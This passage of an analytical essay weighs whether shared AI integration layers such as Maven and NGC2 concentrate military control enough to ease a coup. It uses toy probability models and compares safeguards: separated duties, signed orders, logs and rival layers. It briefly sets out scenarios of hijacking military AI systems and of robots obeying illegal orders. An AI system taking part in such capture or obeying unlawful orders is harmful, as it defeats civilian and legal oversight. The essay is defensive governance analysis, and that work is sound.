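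Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended "least common mechanism", which means minimising the machinery that all users share and depend on. Every user has to be satisfied that shared machinery is safe, which is presumably harder than satisfying one or two of them. Maven is shared machinery of this kind, with more than 100,000 users.

*Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025), by contrast, calls for a single layer that governs and audits every exchange between AI modules, because modules that communicate directly can bypass the checks. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the system to check every request for authority, which is easier with a single layer. Such a layer improves protection against its users but weakens protection against whoever runs it. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules,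 so a shared layer isn't automatically unsafe, but it does need an unusually careful review.

In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson published a security model for commercial software that included separation of duty. Accountants had used this practice long before computers. It means splitting an operation into parts and having a different person carry out each one. When a company buys something, one employee places the order, another records the delivery and a third authorises the payment. An employee who could do all three could pay a fictitious supplier for goods that never came. When the duties are divided, the three employees' records must match one another and the goods in the warehouse, so fraud normally requires a conspiracy.

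One administrator who can edit all the records can make them agree without anyone else's help. The target list at Minab had a similar weakness by accident, because the later checks drew on the same outdated record. Clark and Wilson also required that whoever certifies a procedure should not be able to run it. The Marine Corps describes Maven as contractor-operated, and a contractor that wrote, certified and ran the same software would break this rule. One weakness of Clark and Wilson's model is that it relies heavily on the integrity of application software that companies keep changing.

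The wrong person can also use a layer's authority even when its software is loyal and works as designed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose the file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked only whether the compiler had permission to write there, so it allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

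The compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and could not keep them apart. An integration layer has authority from many more. An artillery unit accepts fire missions from the layer, and a depot might one day accept fuel orders from it, each for a limited purpose. If they can verify only that a message came from the layer, a user's request carries the layer's authority instead of the user's. Weapons that independently checked who had given each order would not have this problem.

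Hardy adds that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became unsafe when somebody later gave the compiler the extra permission. Something similar could happen each time the Pentagon connects another function to Maven. A feature that was harmless while the platform only displayed fuel stocks might become unsafe once the platform can move fuel, and somebody would have to re-examine every older feature to find out. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) warns that AI agents are likely to make such confusions far more common.

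### The arithmetic of capture

A simple model illustrates how much a shared layer could matter. Its numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose a force needs n functions and a plotter captures each one independently with probability p, either by persuading the person who holds it or by taking it from them. The plotter then captures all n functions with probability pⁿ.

Now connect the functions to a layer that has full authority over them, and suppose the plotter captures the layer with chance q. If he fails, he can still go after the functions one by one. His overall chance becomes q + (1 − q)pⁿ. With three functions, p = 0.2 and q = 0.1:

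- Without the layer: 0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent
- With the layer: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.1072, or 10.7 per cent

The layer is only half as likely to fall as any one function, yet it makes the plotter about thirteen times as likely to succeed. With the layer in place, dividing the force further barely helps. A fourth function would cut the risk to 0.16 per cent without the layer, but with it the risk would still be 10.1 per cent, because the total can never be lower than q, the chance that the layer itself falls.

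The layer could arguably protect the functions, for instance by logging every request so that tampering shows. Even if this meant that nobody could capture a function separately, the overall risk would still be q, the chance that a plotter captures the layer. The layer would avoid adding risk only if q were 0.8 per cent or less. A plotter would have to be at least 25 times less likely to capture the layer than to capture a single function without it.

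The model assumes that the functions fall independently, which makes division look safer than it may be. They might not fall independently if the same company's AI model runs inside all of them, or if their commanders belong to the same faction. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that some common cause makes all three functions fall at once. The risk is then 5.8 per cent without the layer and 15.2 per cent with it. The layer still raises the risk, but by a factor of less than three, so a government that has divided its military badly loses less by rejoining it.

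The result also depends on who the plotter is. A head of government already has lawful authority over the people who hold the functions, and most of them may be in the habit of obeying. If each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, he gets all three functions 73 per cent of the time without the layer and 76 per cent with it. The layer matters much more to someone the holders would normally refuse, such as an officer from outside their chain of command, a supplier, or a president whose order is plainly unlawful.

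### When the layer has less than full authority

So far the plotter who captures the layer gets everything. The public accounts of Maven, the Joint Fires Network and NGC2 do not support that assumption, since they describe software that can read, shape and task but not authorise a strike. A more realistic model needs one more number, s, the chance that each holder goes along with the plotter once he has the layer. His overall chance is then qsⁿ + (1 − q)pⁿ. With the same values as before:

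| Chance that each holder goes along once the plotter has the layer | Plotter's overall chance |
|---|---|
| 20% (the layer makes no difference) | 0.8% |
| 60% | 2.9% |
| 90% | 8.0% |
| 100% (the layer has full authority) | 10.7% |

Much of the disagreement about integration layers comes down to the value of s.

If the layer can only read, s probably changes little. The plotter learns where every unit is and how much fuel it has, which helps him plan, but he still has to persuade the same people.

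Someone who controls a layer that shapes what people see may get much more cooperation from the holders of the divided functions, because they need not know that they are helping. An officer who would never join a coup might still close a road if his map showed an attack coming along it. His veto protects the state only against orders that he can recognise as wrong. Software has the same limitation. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes a separation of powers among AI components, in which one proposes an action, another decides whether policy allows it, and a third issues the permission. The separation works only while nobody has tampered with the components that supply the deciding component's inputs.

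Shaping also undermines the independence that division relies on. Three officers who look at the same false map are likely to make the same mistake. If the map had a 60 per cent chance of fooling all three and otherwise fooled none, the plotter's overall chance of success would rise from 2.9 per cent to 6.7 per cent.

A recipient can still decline a task, even though tasking looks more like control. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026) describes business systems in which an AI model plans and coordinates the work, while separate services and policy checks keep authority over any step with serious consequences. The model need not be trustworthy, because it cannot carry out such a step alone. This separation is slow, and the paper's worked example needs 27 exchanges to answer one question, but it shows that a system can coordinate several functions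 without having authority over them. How separate coordination and authority remain in a headquarters depends on how often officers actually decline tasks that look routine.

A government could also leave one function off the layer. If the layer has full authority over two of the three functions and the plotter has to capture the third separately, his overall chance of success drops from 10.7 per cent to 2.7 per cent. In the United States, logistics is currently the closest to this arrangement, since Maven mostly just reads logistics data. But leaving a function off the layer helps only if the plotter needs that function, and a short coup may need few supplies.

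### Using the functions and blocking them

Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of information and unauthorised denial of use. Misusing a layer's power to read information is a violation of the first kind, and misusing its power to shape information is one of the second. Denial of use means stopping legitimate users from doing their work, and someone can do that without any authority over the system, as in Saltzer and Schroeder's example of firing a bullet into a computer.

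Dividing a force by function makes it harder to use and easier to block. In the example with three functions, the plotter has a 0.8 per cent chance of capturing all of them but a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) of capturing at least one, which is enough to stop a force that needs all three. For an undivided force, both figures would be 20 per cent. Adding the layer raises the plotter's chance of blocking the force only slightly, to 54 per cent. A government that divides its forces by function accepts a greater risk of paralysis to reduce the risk of a coup.

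A supplier of the layer can block its use much more easily than it can use the layer itself. In February 2026 the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred it from federal contracts because the company would not loosen its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then made deals with other AI companies. Eight months later it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), and media reports described it as struggling to remove Claude from critical systems.

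Anthropic could refuse certain uses of its model, but this did not let it command soldiers. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes the general risk that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal of service can change what a military is practically able to decide. Claude was an add-on to Maven, and competitors were ready to replace it. Maven itself would presumably take longer to replace, so its supplier could block more than Anthropic could.

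An administrator can block units without visibly shutting anything down. For example, tightening the definition of a "ready unit" can leave some batteries without missions, even though their crews can still fire and might do so if somebody reached them by telephone.

Under division by function, a plotter who can only block action can paralyse the military but can't use it to occupy a ministry. Blocking helps him more under division by force, which is safe only if the loyal forces can move. Suppose there are three complete forces, each captured with chance 0.2, and assume for simplicity that any force still loyal will fight the plotter and win. He then needs all three, which again gives him a 0.8 per cent chance. Now add a shared layer that cannot command any of the forces but can keep the loyal ones in their barracks. If he captures it, he needs only one force, and his overall chance rises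 to 5.6 per cent. That is about half the advantage he would get from a layer with full authority under division by function.

Forethought's account of a coup by hacking has the same pattern. In one of its scenarios, a president hacks into a wide range of military AI systems, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. The paper also proposes that people should be able to shut down autonomous weapons remotely, with a switch that does not depend on a neural network behaving as intended. Such a switch could stop a coup carried out with the weapons it controls, but it could also disable the weapons of loyal forces, so one person should not hold the switches for every force.

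Rival forces therefore protect a state best if they do not share a layer or can fight without one. For example, a coup plotter who paralysed the Saudi army's headquarters would still have had to face the National Guard. By contrast, all the US combatant commands use Maven.

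## The view that authority stays outside the layer

The companies and officers who build and run these platforms mostly deny that controlling the layer means controlling the force. Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in Britain and Europe, told the BBC that "there is always a human that makes the ultimate decision". The BBC asked what would happen if a commander short of time told his officers to approve whatever Maven suggested. Mosley replied that this was a question for Palantir's military customers, since they decide "who gets to make what decision". In his account, Maven is a support tool, and the right to use force stays with those who already held it.

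### Carrying an order and giving one

The U.S. Code's *Combatant commands* provisions set out who may command American forces. Orders for operations run from the President to the Secretary of Defense, and then to the commander of a combatant command. That chain includes neither Palantir nor an administrator with full access to Maven. The law also allows the President to send communications through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, who has no command authority. On this view, Maven resembles the Chairman, because every order could pass through it without giving it, or the people who run it, any right to command.

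Military writers make the same point by separating command from control. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, defines command as an authority and control as the actions a commander uses to exercise it (SCSP, 2024). Machines can help with control, but command "cannot be devolved to machines".

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, build on this distinction. They think militaries should not insist on human control over a machine's actions, because constant supervision loses the benefit of a machine that can act alone. Instead, a commander should state the purpose and the limits, as he would to a junior officer, and leave the method to the machine. They also think a chain of responsibility always exists, because humans decided to deploy the machine.

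In their fictional example, a driverless vehicle carries a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way round would add 7 per cent. The vehicle is in a radio dead zone, so its message fails, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves. A good human driver would probably have done the same. But by the time the commander approved, the software had already chosen which of the commander's instructions to put first.

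History also makes the comparison with the Chairman less reassuring. After the Second World War, the heads of the armed services had no legal command authority over the combatant commands, but they handled the commands' administration. This let them influence operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and some ambiguity about who was in charge lasted until 1986. Defenders of the layer could reply that Congress solved this problem by clarifying the law and could do the same for software.

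Present law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting, but CNN reports that it puts no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI. Mosley himself called the human in the loop "the current set-up". Palantir's UK defence lead told Janes, the defence publisher, that a military can choose how far the system automates targeting, within legal bounds. *Special Report* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes a Palantir representative's example in which the platform sent a message over a military data link to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot had only to confirm by releasing the missile. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which cites documents seen by Bloomberg. The human decision stays outside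 the layer largely because of policy written by the people at the top.

Some military thinkers want to move authority into the software. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue that approving a strike comes too late, because algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also warned that human approval may not be enough. Annett and Giordano would write the commander's intent into the system beforehand, as constraints and weights that strengthen some kinds of behaviour and weaken others while it runs. In their words, "Authority becomes encoded, distributed, and executed across the architecture". This might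 well give a commander more influence than approving or rejecting each strike. But anyone who could alter the weights could then alter the command, and subordinates would have no order to question.

### A president who already commands every function

Even if the government divided surveillance, targeting, logistics and weapons among four suppliers, all four functions would still legally come together under one person. Each combatant commander directs "all aspects of military operations, joint training, and logistics" for the forces assigned to him, and he answers to the Secretary and the President. The clause that sets out the chain of command begins "Unless otherwise directed by the President", so a president can also change the route his orders take. On this reasoning, connecting the four systems gives the president no authority he lacked. Dividing them restrains a supplier or a colonel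 who wants to take over, but not the president.

Having several suppliers, which Forethought recommends as a safeguard, may even strengthen the president, because he can more easily replace a company that refuses him. After the break with Anthropic, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the department had depended on a single AI vendor and would never again be "single-threaded" with one model, CSIS reports. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, when a military uses several companies' models at once, each company loses some of its ability to enforce its own limits on use. The limits that count are then those in government contracts, network rules and operational requirements. Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose", although it also has wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous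 weapons without proper human supervision.

The weakness of this argument is that the right to command doesn't guarantee the ability to get things done. American doctrine, quoted by McGiffin (2024), describes command as "the art of motivating and directing people", and a commander has to motivate people because they can withhold effort. The law also puts many people between a president and a weapon. The Senate confirms each combatant commander. Under the U.S. Code's *Commanders of combatant commands* section, the senior posts on the commander's staff go to officers from every service with significant forces in the command. Forces not assigned to a combatant command stay with their own service's department.

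A determined leader can replace many of these people. A combatant commander may suspend any officer assigned to his command, and the Congressional Research Service noted in September 2026 that the Army and the Navy both had acting secretaries. But replacing people takes time and attracts attention, and the replacements may refuse too.

An integration layer leaves everyone's legal position alone but can reduce the number of people an operation needs, as when about 20 people in Scarlet Dragon did the work of 2,000. Suppose each person who handles an unlawful order has one chance in a thousand of objecting, independently of the others:

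- With 2,000 people, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent.
- With 20 people, it is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 per cent.

These odds are invented, and a single objector may not stop anything. Twenty people who each see the whole operation may also recognise an unlawful order more readily than 2,000 who each see a small part of it. If this made each of the twenty ten times as likely to object, the chance of at least one objection would rise to 18 per cent, still far below the 86 per cent for 2,000 people. The president has the same legal authority in every case. The earlier model, in which a head of government gained only three percentage points from the layer, kept the number of people fixed, so it left out the effect of needing fewer people.

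Hinote (2024), a retired Air Force lieutenant general, describes how much further the process could go in *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams*. Humans would keep the decision to go to war, the general decision to use lethal force and the decision to stop early. Machines would identify targets and match weapons to them, subject to a human veto. A commander would train "command algorithms" in thousands of simulations and send them to subordinate headquarters, so that his intent would be available there even if communications failed. The Secretary of Defense could use such algorithms to allocate scarce forces among the combatant commands.

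Hinote wants staff at each headquarters to notice when an algorithm departs from the commander's intent and to correct it while it runs. This is a sensible safeguard against faulty software, but it offers little protection against a commander whose intent is unlawful, because the staff would be checking the algorithm against that intent.

### Unity of command and its limits

Unity of command means that one commander is responsible for all the forces working towards a goal. Militaries want it because confusion over who is in charge can be deadly. In April 1980, an American attempt to rescue hostages in Iran ended at a desert landing site, where a helicopter hit a transport aircraft and eight servicemen died. In October 1983, a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen at their barracks in Beirut. The Congressional Research Service lists the rescue attempt and the Beirut deployment among the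 failures that some observers blamed on confusion over whether the services or the combatant commanders were in charge. Divided command was only part of the trouble in Iran, where dust and mechanical faults had already left the rescuers short of helicopters. But Congress considered the problem serious enough to pass the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which set up the present chain of command.

Army engineers make a similar case against separate computer systems. In *Connecting the battlefield*, Mills and Rosario (2026) write that collecting data from such systems by hand is too slow for modern war. They want any sensor's information to reach whichever jet, ship or ground unit is best placed to act. If a government kept these systems apart for fear of a coup, more enemy missile launchers would escape and fire again during a war.

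Unity of command does not require a single platform, however. The United States had a unified chain of command for three decades before Project Maven began, even though its services were still buying systems that could hardly exchange data. A better platform helps commanders act faster, but their authority does not depend on it.

American law also does not put all the forces under one officer. After 1945, President Truman and others wanted the services to work together more closely, but some feared that integrating them would produce a military powerful enough to threaten civilian control. The compromise was the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an advisory body with no power to command. Today each combatant commander has unified command of his own forces, but only the Secretary and the President, both civilians, have it over all the combatant commands.

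Because all the combatant commands use Maven, an administrator or supplier with access to the whole platform could reach across forces that no single general may command. The layer joins functions that the law brings together only under the president and the Secretary. Mills and Rosario acknowledge that connecting everything creates "a vast attack surface", and they rely on software that continuously verifies every user and device. This should help keep intruders out, but it is less useful against an administrator whose credentials are genuine.

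### Unified command as the declared aim in China

China openly aims to unify military command at the top. Under Article 93 of the constitution, the Central Military Commission leads the armed forces, and its chairman, Xi Jinping, has overall responsibility for its work. The Communist Party commands the military through its own commission, which has the same name and the same members.

Until January 2016, China divided its high command by function among four general departments, which handled staff work, political work, logistics and armaments. The departments were subordinate to the Commission, but officials complained that they had in effect become a separate level of leadership and were doing much of the Commission's job. Xi replaced them with fifteen smaller bodies directly under the Commission. In 2018 he gave the Commission sole command of the People's Armed Police, which it had previously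 shared with the civilian government. In April 2024 he created the Information Support Force, responsible for the military's information networks, and also placed it directly under the Commission.

These reforms partly support the argument that dividing authority restrains subordinates but not the leader, since Xi strengthened his own position by splitting four powerful departments into fifteen weaker ones. But they also show that legal authority is not enough to ensure control. The Commission had always had full authority over the departments, yet its leaders thought that the people running them held too much of the real power. The Party also makes military commanders share authority with political commissars, which would be unnecessary if it could count on commanders to obey. If the new networks carried orders straight to machines, a Chinese leader might depend less on both commanders and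 commissars.

### A record of who ordered what

When officers give orders by telephone or retype them from one system into another, investigators have to piece together what happened from memories and scattered files. A shared platform could keep the whole sequence in one place, including which model detected the target, who accepted the label, who approved the strike and when. An officer thinking of giving an unlawful order would know he was leaving evidence. Hepworth and colleagues rely on a similar idea for their vehicle, which acts alone but whose decisions people can still observe and verify.

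Such a record can mislead, because it shows that a commander approved a target but not whether he could judge it. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, describes commanders who have ninety seconds to act on AI recommendations that they neither built nor reviewed and cannot fully audit. Experiments on deference to AI advice are a better guide than a log to how much such an approval means. If somebody has moved the launcher on the map, the log will show an officer approving a strike on the wrong place. Investigators can trace the error to that person only if the platform also recorded the change to the map.

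The bigger difficulty is that a log protects people only if someone the controller cannot dismiss reads it. This is easiest to arrange when the suspect is a supplier or a junior officer. If the platform keeps activity logs, government auditors can check a company's changes to the software, and a colonel's superiors can check his orders. An early version of NGC2 reportedly did not keep them. A combatant commander could suspend the officers on his own staff who read the log, but the Secretary's staff could still read it.

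A president can remove many more of the people who read the log. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. These officials investigate wrongdoing inside federal departments. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. A president cannot dismiss Congress, but Congress can read the log only if it receives it. The Congressional Research Service could not find a public way for Congress to directly track even the money that goes to the combatant commands.

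Suppliers are also outside the chain of command. Palantir (2026) wrote in a letter that its risk assessment framework covers "respect for rule of law and political and social stability", and that it considers such risks when it takes on customers and designs uses for them. A supplier may find it harder to ask afterwards what a customer did with the product. Fortune (2026) reports Emil Michael's allegation that Palantir told the Pentagon that Anthropic was asking whether the military had used Anthropic's models in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic disputes this account.

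A commander set on something unlawful could even use the log that ought to restrain him. It may show which officers hesitated, asked for confirmation or let a request expire, and he could suspend them before giving the next order. Under the older arrangement, he might never have found out who had let the paperwork go missing.

Designers could partly address this by having the platform send a copy of each entry to a court or a congressional committee as soon as it writes the entry. The copies would still be available if everyone inside the Pentagon who could read the original were dismissed. This would work better against an abuse of power that lasts for months than against a coup, which may be over before a judge reads the entries.

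## The view that data can be joined without joining control

A log restrains the people who run a layer only after they have used it. Engineers could also limit them beforehand by building a layer that carries data between functions but cannot direct any of them. It would read all the data, shape it as little as possible, and leave tasking and authorising to others. Four designs aim at this, and a government could combine them. How well each one works depends on whether a supplier, an officer or a president is misusing the layer.

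### A federated data mesh

Zhamak Dehghani, a software consultant, proposed the data mesh in 2019 for companies whose central data teams could not keep up with demand. Each department looks after its own data and publishes it in a standard form that other departments can use. In a military mesh, the hunt for the missile launcher might go like this:

1. The surveillance staff keep their own database and list its contents in a shared catalogue.
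2. The targeting staff find the entry and ask for the data. Rules that the surveillance staff wrote determine whether they get it.
3. The targeting staff locate the launcher and pick a battery, using the position and stocks that the battery has published.
4. They send the battery's headquarters a request. The officers there accept it, refuse it or ask for more information.
5. If the battery needs more missiles, its headquarters sends a similar request to the depot, which makes its own decision.

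Access to the network lets people see data, but it doesn't let them give another function work.

The Pentagon has pursued the data-sharing half of this idea. *Data Quality Priorities and Needs*, a set of slides from its AI office, CDAO, asks suppliers to publish to a federated catalogue, register well-documented interfaces and exchange data in common formats. These measures would not stop tasks from being sent through the same interfaces. The U.S. Army describes the NGC2 software from Anduril and Palantir as a "data mesh", and soldiers have received fire missions while trying out NGC2. A mesh keeps control separate only if its designers leave out the means of tasking, or if each function controls which tasks it accepts.

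Busy staff may also undo the separation without meaning to. A headquarters that receives hundreds of requests a day will be tempted to accept some automatically, such as anything a trusted targeting cell marks as urgent. If it does, whoever controls that cell's account can task the battery, even though nobody has changed the mesh.

The slides also ask suppliers to adopt the Pentagon's common system for identity and access. Officers would need only one account, but an administrator of that system might be able to give himself access to every function at once. To prevent this, each function would have to keep its own list of who may send it tasks.

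### Weapons that check their own orders

A battery is safer if it verifies who gave an order instead of trusting the network that delivered it. The usual tool is a digital signature. Each commander has a private key, a secret number stored on a device he carries. The battery's computer has the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. An order to strike the launcher would then go through these steps:

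1. The commander's device shows him the order: which battery, which coordinates, how many missiles and when the order expires.
2. He approves it, and the device signs exactly that text.
3. Maven carries the signed order to the battery.
4. The battery's computer checks the signature against its own list of commanders, and checks that this one may order this kind of strike.
5. It rejects the order if the time has run out or if it has already received the same order.
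6. For a large strike, it also waits for a second commander's signature.

If someone who controls Maven changes one digit of the coordinates, the signature no longer matches. He can still delay or discard the order, but he can't forge one. Signing also deals with the problem in Hardy's compiler story, because the battery acts on the commander's authority and never on Maven's.

The signing device has to be separate from the layer. If Maven showed the commander one target and gave the device another, he would approve a strike on a target he had never seen. If Maven kept the private keys and signed for busy commanders, the check would be worthless.

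Signatures do not protect against false data on the map. If an administrator moves the launcher's marker by 60 m, the commander signs the wrong coordinates in good faith and the order passes every check. The battery needs an independent source, such as its own drone, to catch the error.

Nuclear weapons have had checks like these for more than sixty years. In 1960, members of Congress who visited NATO bases found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for nuclear weapons in Europe. These are locks inside the weapons that prevent them from arming until someone enters the right code. The troops who hold the weapons don't have the code, which reaches them only with an authorised order. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

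The two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or launching one alone. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, on switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew in another centre must do the same before a missile can launch. The crews all belong to one command network, but capturing a single centre isn't enough to fire.

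Locks of this kind work only if the people who run them want them to. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had disliked the launch codes so much that it kept them all set to zeros until 1977. The Air Force denies this.

Neither the two-person rule nor permissive action links restrain the president. He can order a nuclear strike alone, and the two-person rule applies only to the people who carry it out. Permissive action links increased his control, since officers can't use the weapons without a code from above. Requiring signed orders for drones would also increase his control if his signature alone were enough. To restrain him, the drones would have to require a second signature from someone he cannot dismiss, perhaps a judge's for any use of force inside the country.

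Forethought describes a scenario in which a military trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots then obey some illegal orders. A list of required signatures would settle the matter before a crisis, but a head of government would probably have a lot of influence over who is on it. Anyone who could edit the list without anyone else's approval could also make himself a commander.

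### What one independent check is worth

In the earlier example, a plotter captures each of three functions with probability p = 0.2 and the layer with probability q = 0.1. A layer with full authority raises his chance of success from 0.8 to 10.7 per cent.

Now let the layer keep full authority over two functions, while the third checks its orders independently. The plotter can succeed in two ways:

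- He captures the layer, which gives him two functions, and then wins over the third: qp = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.
- He fails to capture the layer and wins over all three functions separately: (1 − q)p³ = 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.0072.

His overall chance is qp + (1 − q)p³ = 0.0272, or 2.7 per cent instead of 10.7. A government would get the same figure by leaving the third function off the layer, but a function that stays on it and checks its orders can still share its data.

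If k functions check independently, the formula becomes qpᵏ + (1 − q)p³:

| Functions that check independently | Plotter's overall chance |
|---|---|
| None | 10.7% |
| One | 2.7% |
| Two | 1.1% |
| All three | 0.8% |

The first check removes about four fifths of the added risk. A government that can add only one check should probably put it on the weapons, since a short coup may need few supplies.

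The calculation assumes that capturing the layer gives the plotter no influence over the third function. This is too optimistic if the layer still supplies that function's map. Suppose the holder believes a false map and goes along one time in four, and otherwise goes along with the usual probability of 0.2. The chance that he goes along is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the plotter's overall chance rises to 4.7 per cent. The check is still worth having, but it works much better if the holder has an independent source of information.

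### State-owned routing over replaceable models

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, a proposal prompted by the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, is aimed only at suppliers. It lists five ways a company can affect what a military does without holding any command or having bad intentions. The company can build refusals into its model, change the model in an update, threaten to withdraw it, or leave the customer unable to find out why the model behaved as it did. The customer may also adapt its habits over time to what the model does well.

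The remedy is for companies to supply the models while the state owns everything around them. Work would pass through six layers:

1. State software takes in the data and records where it came from and how reliable it is.
2. One or more commercial models analyse the data and return results in a common format. They return analysis, never commands.
3. State-controlled routing software chooses which model gets each job and switches to another if one fails.
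4. A review layer applies the state's own rules and sends doubtful or serious cases to people.
5. Authorised officials decide whether to act.
6. A log records the model, its version, the prompt, the rules it triggered and what people did, so that the state can investigate or return to an earlier version.

The proposal includes a test of whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification. A system that merely shuts down safely would not pass, because the military would still have lost its analysis.

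No experiment supports the design yet. Only an outline of the underlying proprietary method, called the "Energetic Paradigm", is public, and its inner workings remain secret, so outsiders cannot judge how well the routing would work. The design also fits Claude better than Maven, because Claude is a model that the Pentagon can replace, while Palantir wrote much of the software that does the routing. The Marine Corps calls Maven government-owned, but owning routing software is of limited use to a government if its own staff cannot maintain it.

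Even if the design works perfectly against suppliers, it may help a head of government who wants to misuse the military. "Constraint sovereignty", one of the powers it reserves for the state, includes control over when a model refuses. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* treats a supplier's built-in refusal as a threat to the state, whereas Forethought treats it as a safeguard against a leader attempting a coup. Forethought wants developers to put rules against helping with coups in both their models and their government contracts. It argues that a leader cannot remove technically enforced terms of service on his own.

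The Anthropic case suggests that a supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard, since the Pentagon could turn to competitors. But the refusal was public, and replacing the model was slow. If the state owned the routing, officials might switch models in an afternoon without having to tell outsiders why.

The capture example can illustrate the trade-off in state ownership. Suppose state ownership cuts a supplier's chance of controlling the layer from 10 to 3 per cent. If the layer has full authority, his overall chance falls from 10.7 to 3.8 per cent. Suppose state ownership also raises a president's chance of controlling the layer from 10 to 90 per cent, because the people who run it now work for him. If he gives an order so plainly unlawful that each holder would go along with a probability of only 0.2, his overall chance rises from 10.7 to 90 per cent. It falls to 18 per cent if one function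 checks independently, and to under 4 per cent if two do. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a state needs independent checks more after it takes over its layer than before.

However, the state could divide control among several institutions instead of giving it all to the president. A legislature could keep the log, a court could approve changes to the rules on domestic force, and the defence ministry could run the routing. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* treats the state as a single actor and does not discuss dividing control within it.

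### Several rival layers

A government could also buy two or more complete layers from different companies and make them exchange data through common interfaces. Allies could do the same. They would need compatible ways of recording sources, rules, logs and approvals, but not the same models.

Everything depends on how the layers connect to the forces. With the same values as before:

- **Both layers can direct every function, and either is enough.** The plotter needs only one of them. He captures at least one with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and his overall chance is 19.6 per cent, nearly double the figure for a single layer.
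- **Both layers must agree before anything moves.** He needs both, with probability 0.01, and his overall chance is 1.8 per cent. But capturing either one now lets him block the whole force, so that chance rises from 10 to 19 per cent.
- **Each of three complete forces has its own layer.** He can take a force through its layer or its commander, which gives him a 28 per cent chance for each. If any force still loyal will fight him and win, he needs all three, and his overall chance is 2.2 per cent.

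Buying a second layer as a backup therefore makes a coup easier if both layers reach everything. The last arrangement is division by force again, and it too depends on loyal forces that are willing to fight.

The Army had the beginnings of such an arrangement while two of its divisions were testing different versions of NGC2. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026) reports that Anduril's Lattice will now be the command-and-control backbone for both. Lockheed Martin, formerly Anduril's counterpart, will help install Anduril's data layer at the 25th Division, which Anduril hoped to finish by the end of 2026. The decision is part of a ten-year contract with Anduril worth up to $20 billion. Army officials and both companies had described the two efforts as complementary, not competing, and nobody had set them up as a guard against coups. Still, the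 case shows how strongly the wish to share data works against keeping two systems. Maven and NGC2 are not fully independent either, since Palantir supplies software for both.

### Whom each design restrains

| Design | Supplier | Officer or administrator | Head of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated data mesh | Partly, if different companies serve different functions | Yes, if each function keeps its own list of who may task it | Hardly, since he commands the people who answer requests |
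| Weapons that check orders | Yes, if the supplier holds no keys and cannot alter the checking software | Yes, for orders beyond his authority | Only if someone he cannot dismiss must also sign |
| State-owned routing over replaceable models | Yes, if state staff can run the routing | Partly, through logs and review, but whoever runs the routing gains power | No, and it may strengthen him |
| Several rival layers | Yes, if no company supplies them all | Yes, if each layer serves a different force | Hardly, unless some of the forces answer to someone else |

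The last column is mostly negative because all four designs assume that the person in charge is legitimate. Engineers can make a weapon require two signatures, but legislators would have to make the second signer independent of the president.

### What American law requires

American law already requires a good deal of modularity, for other reasons. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code requires the Pentagon to use a modular open system approach "to the maximum extent practicable" in its major weapons programmes and, since 2021, in its other acquisition programmes. This means building a system from parts that can be added, removed or replaced separately. The interfaces between the parts should follow widely accepted standards where suitable ones exist. Otherwise the supplier must provide machine-readable descriptions of how data passes through the interfaces and documentation of what the fields mean.

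Congress wanted more competition, faster innovation and systems that work together. A related 2021 provision requires rules to help the Pentagon "generate diverse and recomposable kill chains", the sequences from finding a target to striking it. The law makes parts easier to separate so that the military can join them in new ways, which is close to the opposite of keeping them apart.

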